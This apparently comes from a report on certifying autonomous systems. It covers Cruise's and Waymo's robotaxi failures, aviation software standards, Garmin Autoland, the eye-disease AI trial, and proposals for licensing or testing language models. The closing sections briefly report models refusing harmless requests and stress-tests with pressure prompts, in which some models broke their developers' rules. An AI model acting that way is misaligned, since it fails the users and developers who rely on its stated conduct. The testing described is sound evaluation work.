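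Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was again a problem for ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. A hazard analysis under ISO 21448 should have asked when pulling over could be dangerous. A safety-case reviewer could have found the same gap by comparing how long remote staff took to connect with how long the car stayed stopped. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so they had no chance to intervene before it moved.

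### What Cruise told its regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators, Cruise representatives tried to play a video that showed it and waited for questions instead of describing it. Connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings, and Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

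Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in a filing with another California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors was also the law firm's client, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'.

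The U.S. Attorney's Office later announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In a separate order with NHTSA, it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and said it had added missing details to four crash reports.

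Cruise already had a safety management system, which General Motors had mentioned to investors. It also had a written plan for responding to serious crashes, but at least one employee said the team abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive." An auditor would have found the plan by checking for one, but would have had to run a drill to find out whether people would use it.

The episode shows a weakness of both audits and safety cases, which is that they rely heavily on what the developer discloses. In a track test, an outside laboratory can see for itself that a dummy is under the car. But a regulator that relies on track tests still needs honest reports once the cars are in service to learn which tests are missing.

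### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, included school buses in its own list of competencies in 2017. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. The company updated the software on November 17 and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than people do.

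The school district in Austin, Texas, then told NHTSA about five more incidents that month, after the update. By early January, the district had counted 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In December, Waymo had filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the NTSB is investigating later incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026.

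This competency was easy to test. A tester needs a bus, a road and a rule about how long the car must wait, and must watch long enough to see whether the car moves off too soon. The date of the test also matters. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall applied to software released from August 20 until just before November 5, 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. A car could then have passed in July and failed in September, so a certificate based on the July test would have been out of date.

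Rerunning the test after each update would have been a better safeguard. Waymo may have done something similar, but the later incidents show that its checks after the fix were inadequate. A process auditor could have asked what evidence the company had before it declared the problem solved. A safety-case reviewer could have gone further and required Waymo to treat every illegal pass, which the Austin district was already documenting, as evidence against its claim that the cars stop for buses.

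### Construction zones, floods and emergency crews

On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed freeway ramps six times. A company safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into*. In late May, Waymo suspended freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On June 12, it notified NHTSA of a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in all.

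Waymo's monitoring worked to the extent that its committee met the day after the second group of incidents, but about a month passed before the company took its cars off freeways. The suspension could have been automatic if a safety case had included a limit agreed beforehand, such as two entries into closed roads.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation of the defect. The software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Cones on an empty test track might expose the first problem, but the second might appear only if the tester adds another hazard, such as a fast vehicle in the next lane. A car can therefore pass separate tests for construction zones and for other traffic and still make the wrong choice when it meets both.

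The day before the freeway suspension, Waymo paused all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. It had issued a recall over flooding two weeks earlier. Unlike with school buses, the company can keep its cars away from floods by changing the operational design domain. A reviewer would have to ask how the company knows that a street is flooding before a car reaches it.

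Emergency crews have complained about robotaxis for longer. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders in San Francisco before the 2023 crash. In July 2026, NHTSA's Jonathan Morrison was still calling on driverless car companies to fix the problem. He told Bloomberg News that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move the cars.

A tester can check whether a car stops short of a fire hose or obeys a firefighter's hand signals. But if the car has already stopped in the wrong place, the outcome depends on how quickly remote staff answer, whether they can move it, and whether the firefighters know how to reach them. Reviewing the company's training records wouldn't be enough to check this, but auditors could hold a drill with a fire department.

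### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes several comparisons. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type, road type, and unreported crashes.

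Insurance claims showed a similar result over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are a useful check because they partly reflect who was responsible, whereas a crash count also includes cases where someone else hit a stationary robotaxi.

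The newest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* analyzes the mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with those reductions, but they don't include mileage, so they can't be used to calculate how often the cars crash.

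These results are strong evidence about injuries. Kalra and Paddock's calculations suggested that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate, and Waymo has driven far more. But researchers at Waymo took part in the main studies, so an independent group should repeat them with the same data. The newest study also covers only about a third of the 170.7 million driverless miles Waymo had reported by December 2025, and Waymo's reported total reached 200 million by February 2026. The study came out before the freeway incidents of April 2026.

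Deaths remain much harder to assess. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about two deaths in 200 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would not establish that the fleet was safer.

### A low crash rate with a missing skill

A crash rate combines thousands of situations, and common ones dominate it. A fleet can therefore do much better than people overall while doing much worse in a situation that it seldom meets. In this example, with invented figures, one illegal pass of a school bus in 10,000 injures someone:

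| Per million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes away from school buses | 4 | 0.8 |
| Stopped school buses encountered | 100 | 100 |
| Buses passed illegally | 1 | 50 |
| Injury crashes at school buses | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| All injury crashes | 4.0001 | 0.805 |

The fleet's overall injury rate is about 80% lower than that of human drivers, but the fleet is 50 times as dangerous as they are around school buses. The overall rate would barely change even if the cars ignored every school bus, so a regulator who looked only at that rate would approve the fleet.

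If a regulator took a driverless fleet off the road until it handled school buses properly, and people drove those miles instead, more people would be injured. But the regulator usually has other options, such as keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours. Austin's school district asked Waymo for something like this. The benefits and risks also fall on different people, since a child getting off a bus gains little from safer intersections across town. And finding and fixing this fault is easier than making all driving safer.

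The district's figures aren't enough to check Waymo's statement that its updated cars handled school buses better than people do. The district counted illegal passes, but a comparison also requires the number of stopped buses the cars met and a comparable count for human drivers.

Even a fair comparison with a human driver can leave out how the car was driven before the hazard appeared. After a Waymo hit a pedestrian near a school, the company said that a fully attentive human would have hit the person at about 14 mph, faster than its car did, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo based this on its own model of a human driver "in this same situation." If the model starts at the car's actual speed, the comparison doesn't test whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA's ongoing investigation comes closer to that question because it covers how Waymo intends its cars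 to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

### The small sample from Germany and Japan

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule with a formula for cut-ins, does require tests, but approvals under it provide only a very small sample. Honda began leasing 100 Legend sedans with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021, after the government approved the system under closely related national rules. That December, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157.

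If each of the 100 Hondas used its system for 1,000 miles a year, the fleet would need 16 years to cover the 1.6 million crash-free miles that would match the human rate of reported crashes. Nobody appears to have published a crash rate for either company's system. A good record would also be weak evidence about robotaxis. Both systems started in slow traffic on divided highways, with a person ready to take over, so they didn't have to deal with school buses or pedestrians at crosswalks.

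### Why the record does not compare the approaches

American law did not require Uber, Cruise or Waymo to pass a federal driving test or submit a safety case, so the companies chose their own checks. Waymo listed competencies, tested its software against a model of a human driver and developed its own safety case. Its low injury rate might be due to any of these, or to its sensors, its money or its choice of cities. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the school bus failures whether Waymo lacked a good test or had one and ignored the result.

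Arizona and California had different rules, but two crashes are too few to compare the states' approaches. Arizona had no application process for cars like Uber's when the Tempe crash happened. Cruise had permits from two California agencies, and its car still dragged a pedestrian. The comparison is also difficult because Uber's car was an experimental vehicle with an operator, while Cruise's was in commercial service without one.

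The public record also seldom includes faults that a company catches before release. If a company's tests catch 99 of 100 dangerous faults and the last one causes a recall, outsiders see only the recall. A company that tests badly could look better if it drives very few miles.

A regulator could compare the approaches more directly by using software that a company has already recalled. It could give the faulty version to a test laboratory, the development records to an auditor and the safety case to a reviewer, without telling any of them what went wrong. The school bus fault is too well known for this, but companies have fixed many others that never made the news. If the regulator repeated this with several dozen faults, it could count how many faults each evaluator found, how many false alarms each raised, and which faults all three missed.

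## How aircraft and diagnostic software have been certified

American robotaxi companies have mostly chosen their own safety checks, but regulators of aircraft and medical software tell developers what evidence to provide. Aviation authorities certify software mainly by reviewing how its developer built it, and they certify pilots by examination. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied heavily on a clinical trial when it authorized software that detects an eye disease without a doctor's review.

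### How DO-178C works

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B, is the main standard for aircraft software. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compares it with car standards and classes it as a process standard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its airworthiness rules.

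Before the developer applies the standard, engineers assess how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. As Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains, the severity of that effect determines the software's level, from A to E:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
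| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something the developer has to achieve and document, such as testing every requirement. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level. At higher levels, more of the work has to be checked by someone who didn't produce it.

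The level depends on severity alone because software errors aren't random, whereas ISO 26262 also counts exposure and controllability. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control that fails to slow a car on a tightly curved exit ramp. The crash could kill someone (S3), but the situation is fairly rare (E2) and the driver can supposedly cope (C0 or C1), so in that situation, at least, the hazard falls into the lowest class, QM. A standard based on severity alone would not lower the class for those reasons. But it still depends on judging severity correctly, and Boeing misjudged it for the 737 MAX.

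Traceability means that a reviewer can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. If a requirement calls for an alarm when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, the reviewer can find the code that sounds the alarm and the tests for it. If the reviewer finds code that doesn't trace back to any requirement, the developer has to explain or remove it. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* describes how traceability records show that the software contains only functions the requirements call for.

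The developer writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. For the alarm, one test at low altitude with the gear up could run every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A is stricter and needs at least three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. None of these tests checks whether 500 feet is the right height for the alarm, because DO-178C takes the safety requirements as given.

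### What a pilot's test takes for granted

An applicant for an American private pilot certificate normally has to log at least 40 hours of flight time and pass a written test before taking the practical test. An examiner asks questions and then watches the applicant fly. In a steep turn, the applicant has to bank at about 45 degrees while keeping within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed. In a short-field landing, the aircraft has to touch down no more than 200 feet beyond a chosen point.

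These are behavioral competencies with numerical pass marks. The examiner can sample only a few tasks in one flight, but also asks about risks and judges the applicant's decisions. Like a driving examiner, the pilot's examiner assumes the applicant has ordinary common sense and can, for example, recognize a cow on the runway.

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, describes the same division in the US Navy. Officials clear an aircraft through an engineering process, on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. Qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process," in which a commanding officer relies on the pilot's judgment in abnormal conditions. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot whose judgment the officer can rely on.

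### Garmin's emergency landing system

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, found a way to certify an autonomous function under the existing rules. Its Autoland system can land a small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can take over by itself if it detects erratic flying and the pilot doesn't respond. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

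*Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021) describes the system's narrow task. The system needs an airport with a published satellite-guided approach, and it normally searches within 200 nautical miles. It avoids known terrain and bad weather but can't follow instructions from air traffic control, so it broadcasts its plans and controllers move other aircraft out of the way. It may not work if the aircraft has a mechanical problem, runs out of fuel or has someone slumped over the controls. Pilots are not allowed to use it for an ordinary landing.

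The FAA approved Autoland as part of a particular aircraft's design, rather than licensing it as it would a pilot. The first approval was for the Piper M600 in May 2020. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* explains that each aircraft manufacturer had to obtain a type certificate that covered the system. Flying's *Piper and Garmin Certify Autoland on Halo M600SLS* (2020) reports that the last flight tests included coordination with air traffic control and other scenarios. New models still need approval, as Daleo (2026) reported in *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*. For older aircraft, an installer can use a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design.

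Wes Ryan, who led the FAA's work on pilotless aircraft, told a webinar that the key was to "bound where it can be used and how it can be used" (Aviation Today, 2020). The emergency also changes what failure rate is acceptable. If the pilot is unconscious and nobody else can fly, even a hypothetical system that landed safely only 95 times in 100 would save most of the people on board. The same failure rate would be far too high for routine landings. Garmin told Aerospace America that a system for routine landings would be much harder to certify.

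The first real activation of Garmin's Emergency Autoland came on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system took over, flew to an airport near Denver and landed safely. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation," but AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. The operator said the pilots chose to leave the system on because of icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained pressure loss, and were ready to take over.

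The landing showed that Autoland could cope with a real emergency in difficult conditions. The false broadcast also resulted from its design, which assumes that a pilot who hasn't taken back control is incapacitated. Controllers who believe the broadcast may handle the flight differently.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded real activation, according to Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). A system that worked only half the time would have had a 50% chance of the same record. Confidence in Autoland therefore comes mostly from its engineering and test flights.

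### Learned software in aircraft

DO-178C works for the landing-gear alarm because engineers can write down when it should sound. Traceability fails for a neural network that finds runways in camera images because engineers can't fully specify what a runway looks like. The same problem makes a pedestrian detector hard to verify under ISO 26262.

Structural coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks, because the program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single photograph of an empty runway could exercise nearly all the code, even if the network would fail to detect the same runway under snow.

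The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. The developer first defines the conditions in which the network will work and the data needed to represent them. For the runway detector, these might include snow, low sun and different approach angles. The developer then has to:

- check that the data meet those requirements, and keep the training and test data separate
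- record how it trained the network, so that others can review the choices
- measure how well the trained network handles new images and small disturbances
- test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion can change its behavior.

EASA draws this process as a W because it adds a second V to the usual V-shaped development process. Developers now trace each requirement to the data and test results instead of to particular lines of code. As under ISO/PAS 8800, they can still overlook a condition that matters.

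In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). They cover learned systems that assist people or work alongside them, and address learning assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also takes a gradual approach, and separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue. An authority can at least test a fixed version of a system that has stopped learning.

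### A simple monitor for a complex function

Another approach is to accept that nobody can fully verify the complex software and to limit what it can do. Under run-time assurance, a simple monitor watches the aircraft and switches to a trusted backup before the complex function can cause harm. The developer verifies the monitor, the switch and the backup to a high standard. ASTM International, a standards organization, published a standard practice for this, F3269, in 2017.

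Suppose a learned program steers a drone that must not cross a boundary. The backup simply brakes and hovers. If switching takes t seconds, the drone flies at speed v and the backup brakes at rate a, the monitor has to act when the distance to the boundary falls to

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s, with half a second to switch and braking of 4 m/s², that distance is 10 + 50 = 60 meters. A tailwind that raised the drone's ground speed to 25 m/s would increase it to about 91 meters. Engineers can check this monitor thoroughly because it uses only position, speed and a formula. If its measurements are right and the backup works, the drone stays inside whatever the learned program does.

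Autoland uses a similar arrangement, except that the complex function is the pilot. It monitors for signs that the pilot has stopped flying safely, then takes over.

The method works best when engineers can define the danger by something a simple device can measure. A car's monitor could enforce a speed limit, but to prevent a collision with a pedestrian, it would have to detect the pedestrian, which would require much of the complicated perception software it was meant to guard against. Radar could cover some cases without identifying the object, but it would cause more false stops.

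The backup also has to be safe wherever the monitor uses it. Hovering is safe for a drone with enough battery, but a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while carrying out what its software treated as a safe response to a crash. A monitor that intervenes too readily may also cause many unnecessary stops for passengers. Run-time assurance can therefore replace some verification of a learned function, but only for dangers the monitor can detect and the backup can resolve.

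### Licensing exams for machines

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot then at Duke University, wanted autonomous systems to face more of the checks that people face. In an interview described in *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), she argued that driverless cars should have to pass a vision test. California tested human drivers' eyesight but not the software that combined data from a car's cameras, radar and other sensors. In 2019 she proposed adapting human licensing exams to certify autonomous systems more generally.

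Her proposal addresses an omission, because a process auditor may never find out how well the finished system recognizes objects. But the tests would need a lot of adaptation. A short eyesight test is enough for people because someone who can read small letters on an eye chart can usually also recognize a truck. A camera can have excellent resolution while its software mistakes the side of a white truck for sky. A vision test for a machine would have to cover many objects, backgrounds and kinds of weather, so it would be more like the scenario tests already described.

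The pilot's oral examination would be harder to copy for machines. When an applicant explains why icing is dangerous, the examiner has some reason to expect sensible decisions near ice. A machine could store the correct answer without using it to fly. Examiners also largely assume that human applicants can respond flexibly to danger. Cummings told congressional staff that driverless cars lacked human drivers' flexibility in dangerous situations, according to Duke Today (2018).

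IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), written for the US Defense Department, considered systems that keep learning in service. Such a system can later react differently to the same input, so testing it comprehensively beforehand is impractical or impossible. IDA proposed licensing a system only within limits identified during testing, and collecting evidence throughout development and use. Some licenses would cover only a particular combination of person and machine. A license could be extended as evidence accumulates, much as pilots gain experience and then qualify for more demanding aircraft, but someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies each extension.

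*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. A familiar exam could help the public understand what a regulator has checked, but it could also lead people to assume a pass proves more than it does.

### A trial for diagnostic software

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. The software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina and, without a doctor interpreting them, reports whether a patient has more than a mild form of the disease. If so, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist.

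In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy on people with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with the disease. They enrolled 900 participants at ten primary care sites in 2017. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a separate center graded these images without knowing the software's results.

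The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software before it began and kept the results from the maker until the end. The researchers agreed on the design, accuracy targets and statistical tests with input from the FDA. The maker therefore couldn't adjust the software to fit the trial's patients or switch to a more favorable measure afterward.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom it correctly clears. The main results covered the 819 participants with usable answers from both the software and the experts:

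| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum that the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial succeeded because both intervals lay above the minimums. Measured sensitivity also exceeded the 85% target, but its interval extended below 85%, so the trial didn't establish that true sensitivity was above the target.

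The software found 173 of the 198 participants with the disease. It missed one of the 38 whose photographs showed a sight-threatening form. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies that found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for eye specialists examining patients directly, but those specialists did not examine the patients in this trial.

The researchers also checked whether missing data could have changed the verdict. If the software had been wrong about all 40 participants who had no complete expert grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the minimum. In another 33 cases, the software reported that the photographs weren't good enough, which is a useful safeguard as long as the clinic then sends those patients to someone else.

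The diagnostic software's sensitivity was about 87%, down from the 97% that an almost identical version had achieved on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and a more demanding comparison. A regulator who relied on the laboratory score would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases instead of about 13.

The FDA authorized the software in April 2018. The trial was only part of the evidence, since the agency also requires user training and software checks based on a hazard analysis for this type of device. But the trial gave the agency a direct measurement of the finished product, which neither DO-178C nor ISO 26262 provides.

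Other developers have since used the same approach. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a different system in over 1,200 patients.

### Changing the software afterward

A trial of locked software provides weaker evidence about later versions. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

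For example, a plan might let a developer retrain a system that detects an eye disease on more images, as long as its sensitivity and specificity don't fall when it is tested on new patients. Using the system to look for another disease would need a new application to the agency. This approach avoids both repeating the whole trial after every update and trusting the manufacturer to decide which updates are harmless. However, the agency has to judge in advance which tests would reveal a bad change, which will be harder for software with many functions.

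Some changes are large enough to justify another trial. The maker of IDx-DR later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of that combination at eight clinics, with publicly registered targets and methods.

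### Why a trial was enough for one disease

The eye software has one task, and experts can check its answer. Cases are also common. Over 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, and medical societies recommend that they have an eye exam every year, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. About a quarter of the trial's participants had the eye disease, partly because the researchers recruited extra people at high risk, and it took only months to find enough cases.

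The acceptable error rate matters just as much. A trial can measure a miss rate of around 13% with a couple of hundred sick patients. If the FDA had required 95% confidence that the software missed fewer than 1 case in 10,000, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 sick patients with no misses. At the trial's rate of disease, they would have had to enroll roughly 125,000 people. Regulators could accept a higher miss rate because fewer than half of people with diabetes were getting the recommended eye exams, and a patient whom the software misses may still be diagnosed the following year, whereas a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect may be killed.

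Each patient is also a separate case. The software's answer doesn't change the photograph, whereas a car's braking changes what the driver behind does next. Researchers can therefore test the software by collecting images and counting its errors, without simulating how the world would react.

Even this trial measured a proxy, since it counted correct diagnoses rather than how many people kept their sight. The proxy is good because doctors already have strong evidence that early detection and treatment prevent vision loss. Coglianese and Lazer's theory favors performance-based rules in this situation.

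The result applies only to the task the researchers tested. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It wasn't designed to look for glaucoma, so these six cases didn't count as errors, but an eye doctor might have noticed the enlarged cups.

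## Testing the behavior of general-purpose AI models

One clinical trial could support a certificate for the eye software because the software had one task. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks, including drafting a contract, explaining a blood test and writing a program. Companies build these models into many products, and the models' developers can't foresee every use. Somebody therefore has to decide which behavior to test before such a model can be certified by its behavior.

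### Why buyers would want tests

A hospital that buys a model to answer patients' messages can't determine whether the answers will be safe by reading the model's billions of parameters or by knowing how the developer built it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

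Language models are also unusually easy to test. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and anyone with access can ask them without the developer's help. Language models therefore look like better candidates than cars for performance-based rules under Coglianese and Lazer's criterion of measurable results, as long as their test answers are a good guide to how they behave in use.

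The usual tests measure general faults, such as making up facts or refusing harmless requests, but Rhodes and Singer (2026) point out in *BMMS* that a bank or broker needs to know whether the model follows the particular rules that bind the business. A competency standard would need a list of such rules, which could come from professional licensing or from the specifications that AI developers publish for their models.

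### Licensing clinical AI like a clinician

The FDA has cleared over 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. As of April 2026, it had not authorized any generative model. Bressman and colleagues think that a model which interprets lab results, doses drugs and counsels patients is more like a clinician than a device, and they propose licensing it like one. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces their comparison, which this table shortens:

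| | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before licensing | A degree, board exams and supervised training | Tests of predefined competencies, then a supervised pilot at an accredited center |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | The same, set for each function |
| Local permission | The hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | The hospital's AI committee does the same and can switch the system off |
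| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic exams | An annual rerun of updated tests, and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A state board can suspend or revoke the license | A digital board can also order a fix or put the system on probation |

The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer would take on liability as the system gained autonomy. Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed licensing, especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision.

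The supervised pilot is the most useful part of the proposal because it can expose problems that an exam does not test for. The annual retest is weaker because doctors change slowly, but a developer may replace a model several times a year. Licensing would therefore also require a retest after each significant update.

### Utah's pilots

Utah went ahead without such a scheme in January 2026, when its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions under a 12-month agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

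The evidence for the system's competence came largely from the company. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure doesn't show how serious the other 1% were, and a plan that matches a physician's can still be wrong. The company also had physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before full automation (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

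That review is a small version of the supervised pilot. If the physicians found no errors in 250 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. The 250 might also not include the most important cases. If one request in 500 came from a patient with a new condition that made the drug dangerous, there would be a 61% chance that the physicians saw no such request.

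In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter about the pilot, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board wanted Utah to suspend the pilot immediately (Cabrera, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, 2026). Utah instead added three pilots in October. They cover first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The pilots could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). This time the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

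The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that these agreements are temporary relief from regulation and do not endorse or approve a company's technology. They are therefore not licenses, though patients might not realize this. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) objects that companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and promise to study performance later. He wants common competencies and a central authority. He also thinks that passing a board-style exam is no longer good evidence of competence, because a model can excel at exam questions and still make things up or tell patients what they want to hear.

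Some advocates of medical AI worry more about established doctors blocking it. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), written for state legislatures, also borrows from the supervised practice of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but it would require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting what AI may do. One of the main advantages of a license is that a board can narrow a system's scope after finding a fault, and the supermajority requirement would make that hard.

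### Developers' specifications as the standard

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how each company wants its models to behave. A certifier could turn them into tests and check whether the models comply.

Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents, including two developers' specifications, financial regulations and AI laws. They had three AI models judge whether an AI system could obey or break each rule in a single response or action. By majority vote, 68% of the rules from the developers' specifications qualified, compared with 25% of those from financial conduct regulations. Regulations mostly bind companies. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The duty falls on the provider, even though the system makes the disclosure.

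They then wrote four prompts for each rule they tested: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the answers. On the rules that each developer's document treats as firm, Claude Haiku broke none in 88 prompts and Claude Sonnet broke them in 3 of 87. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke them in 58 of 160, or 36%. If a rule counts as broken when the model fails any of its prompts, GPT-4o broke 71% of these rules.

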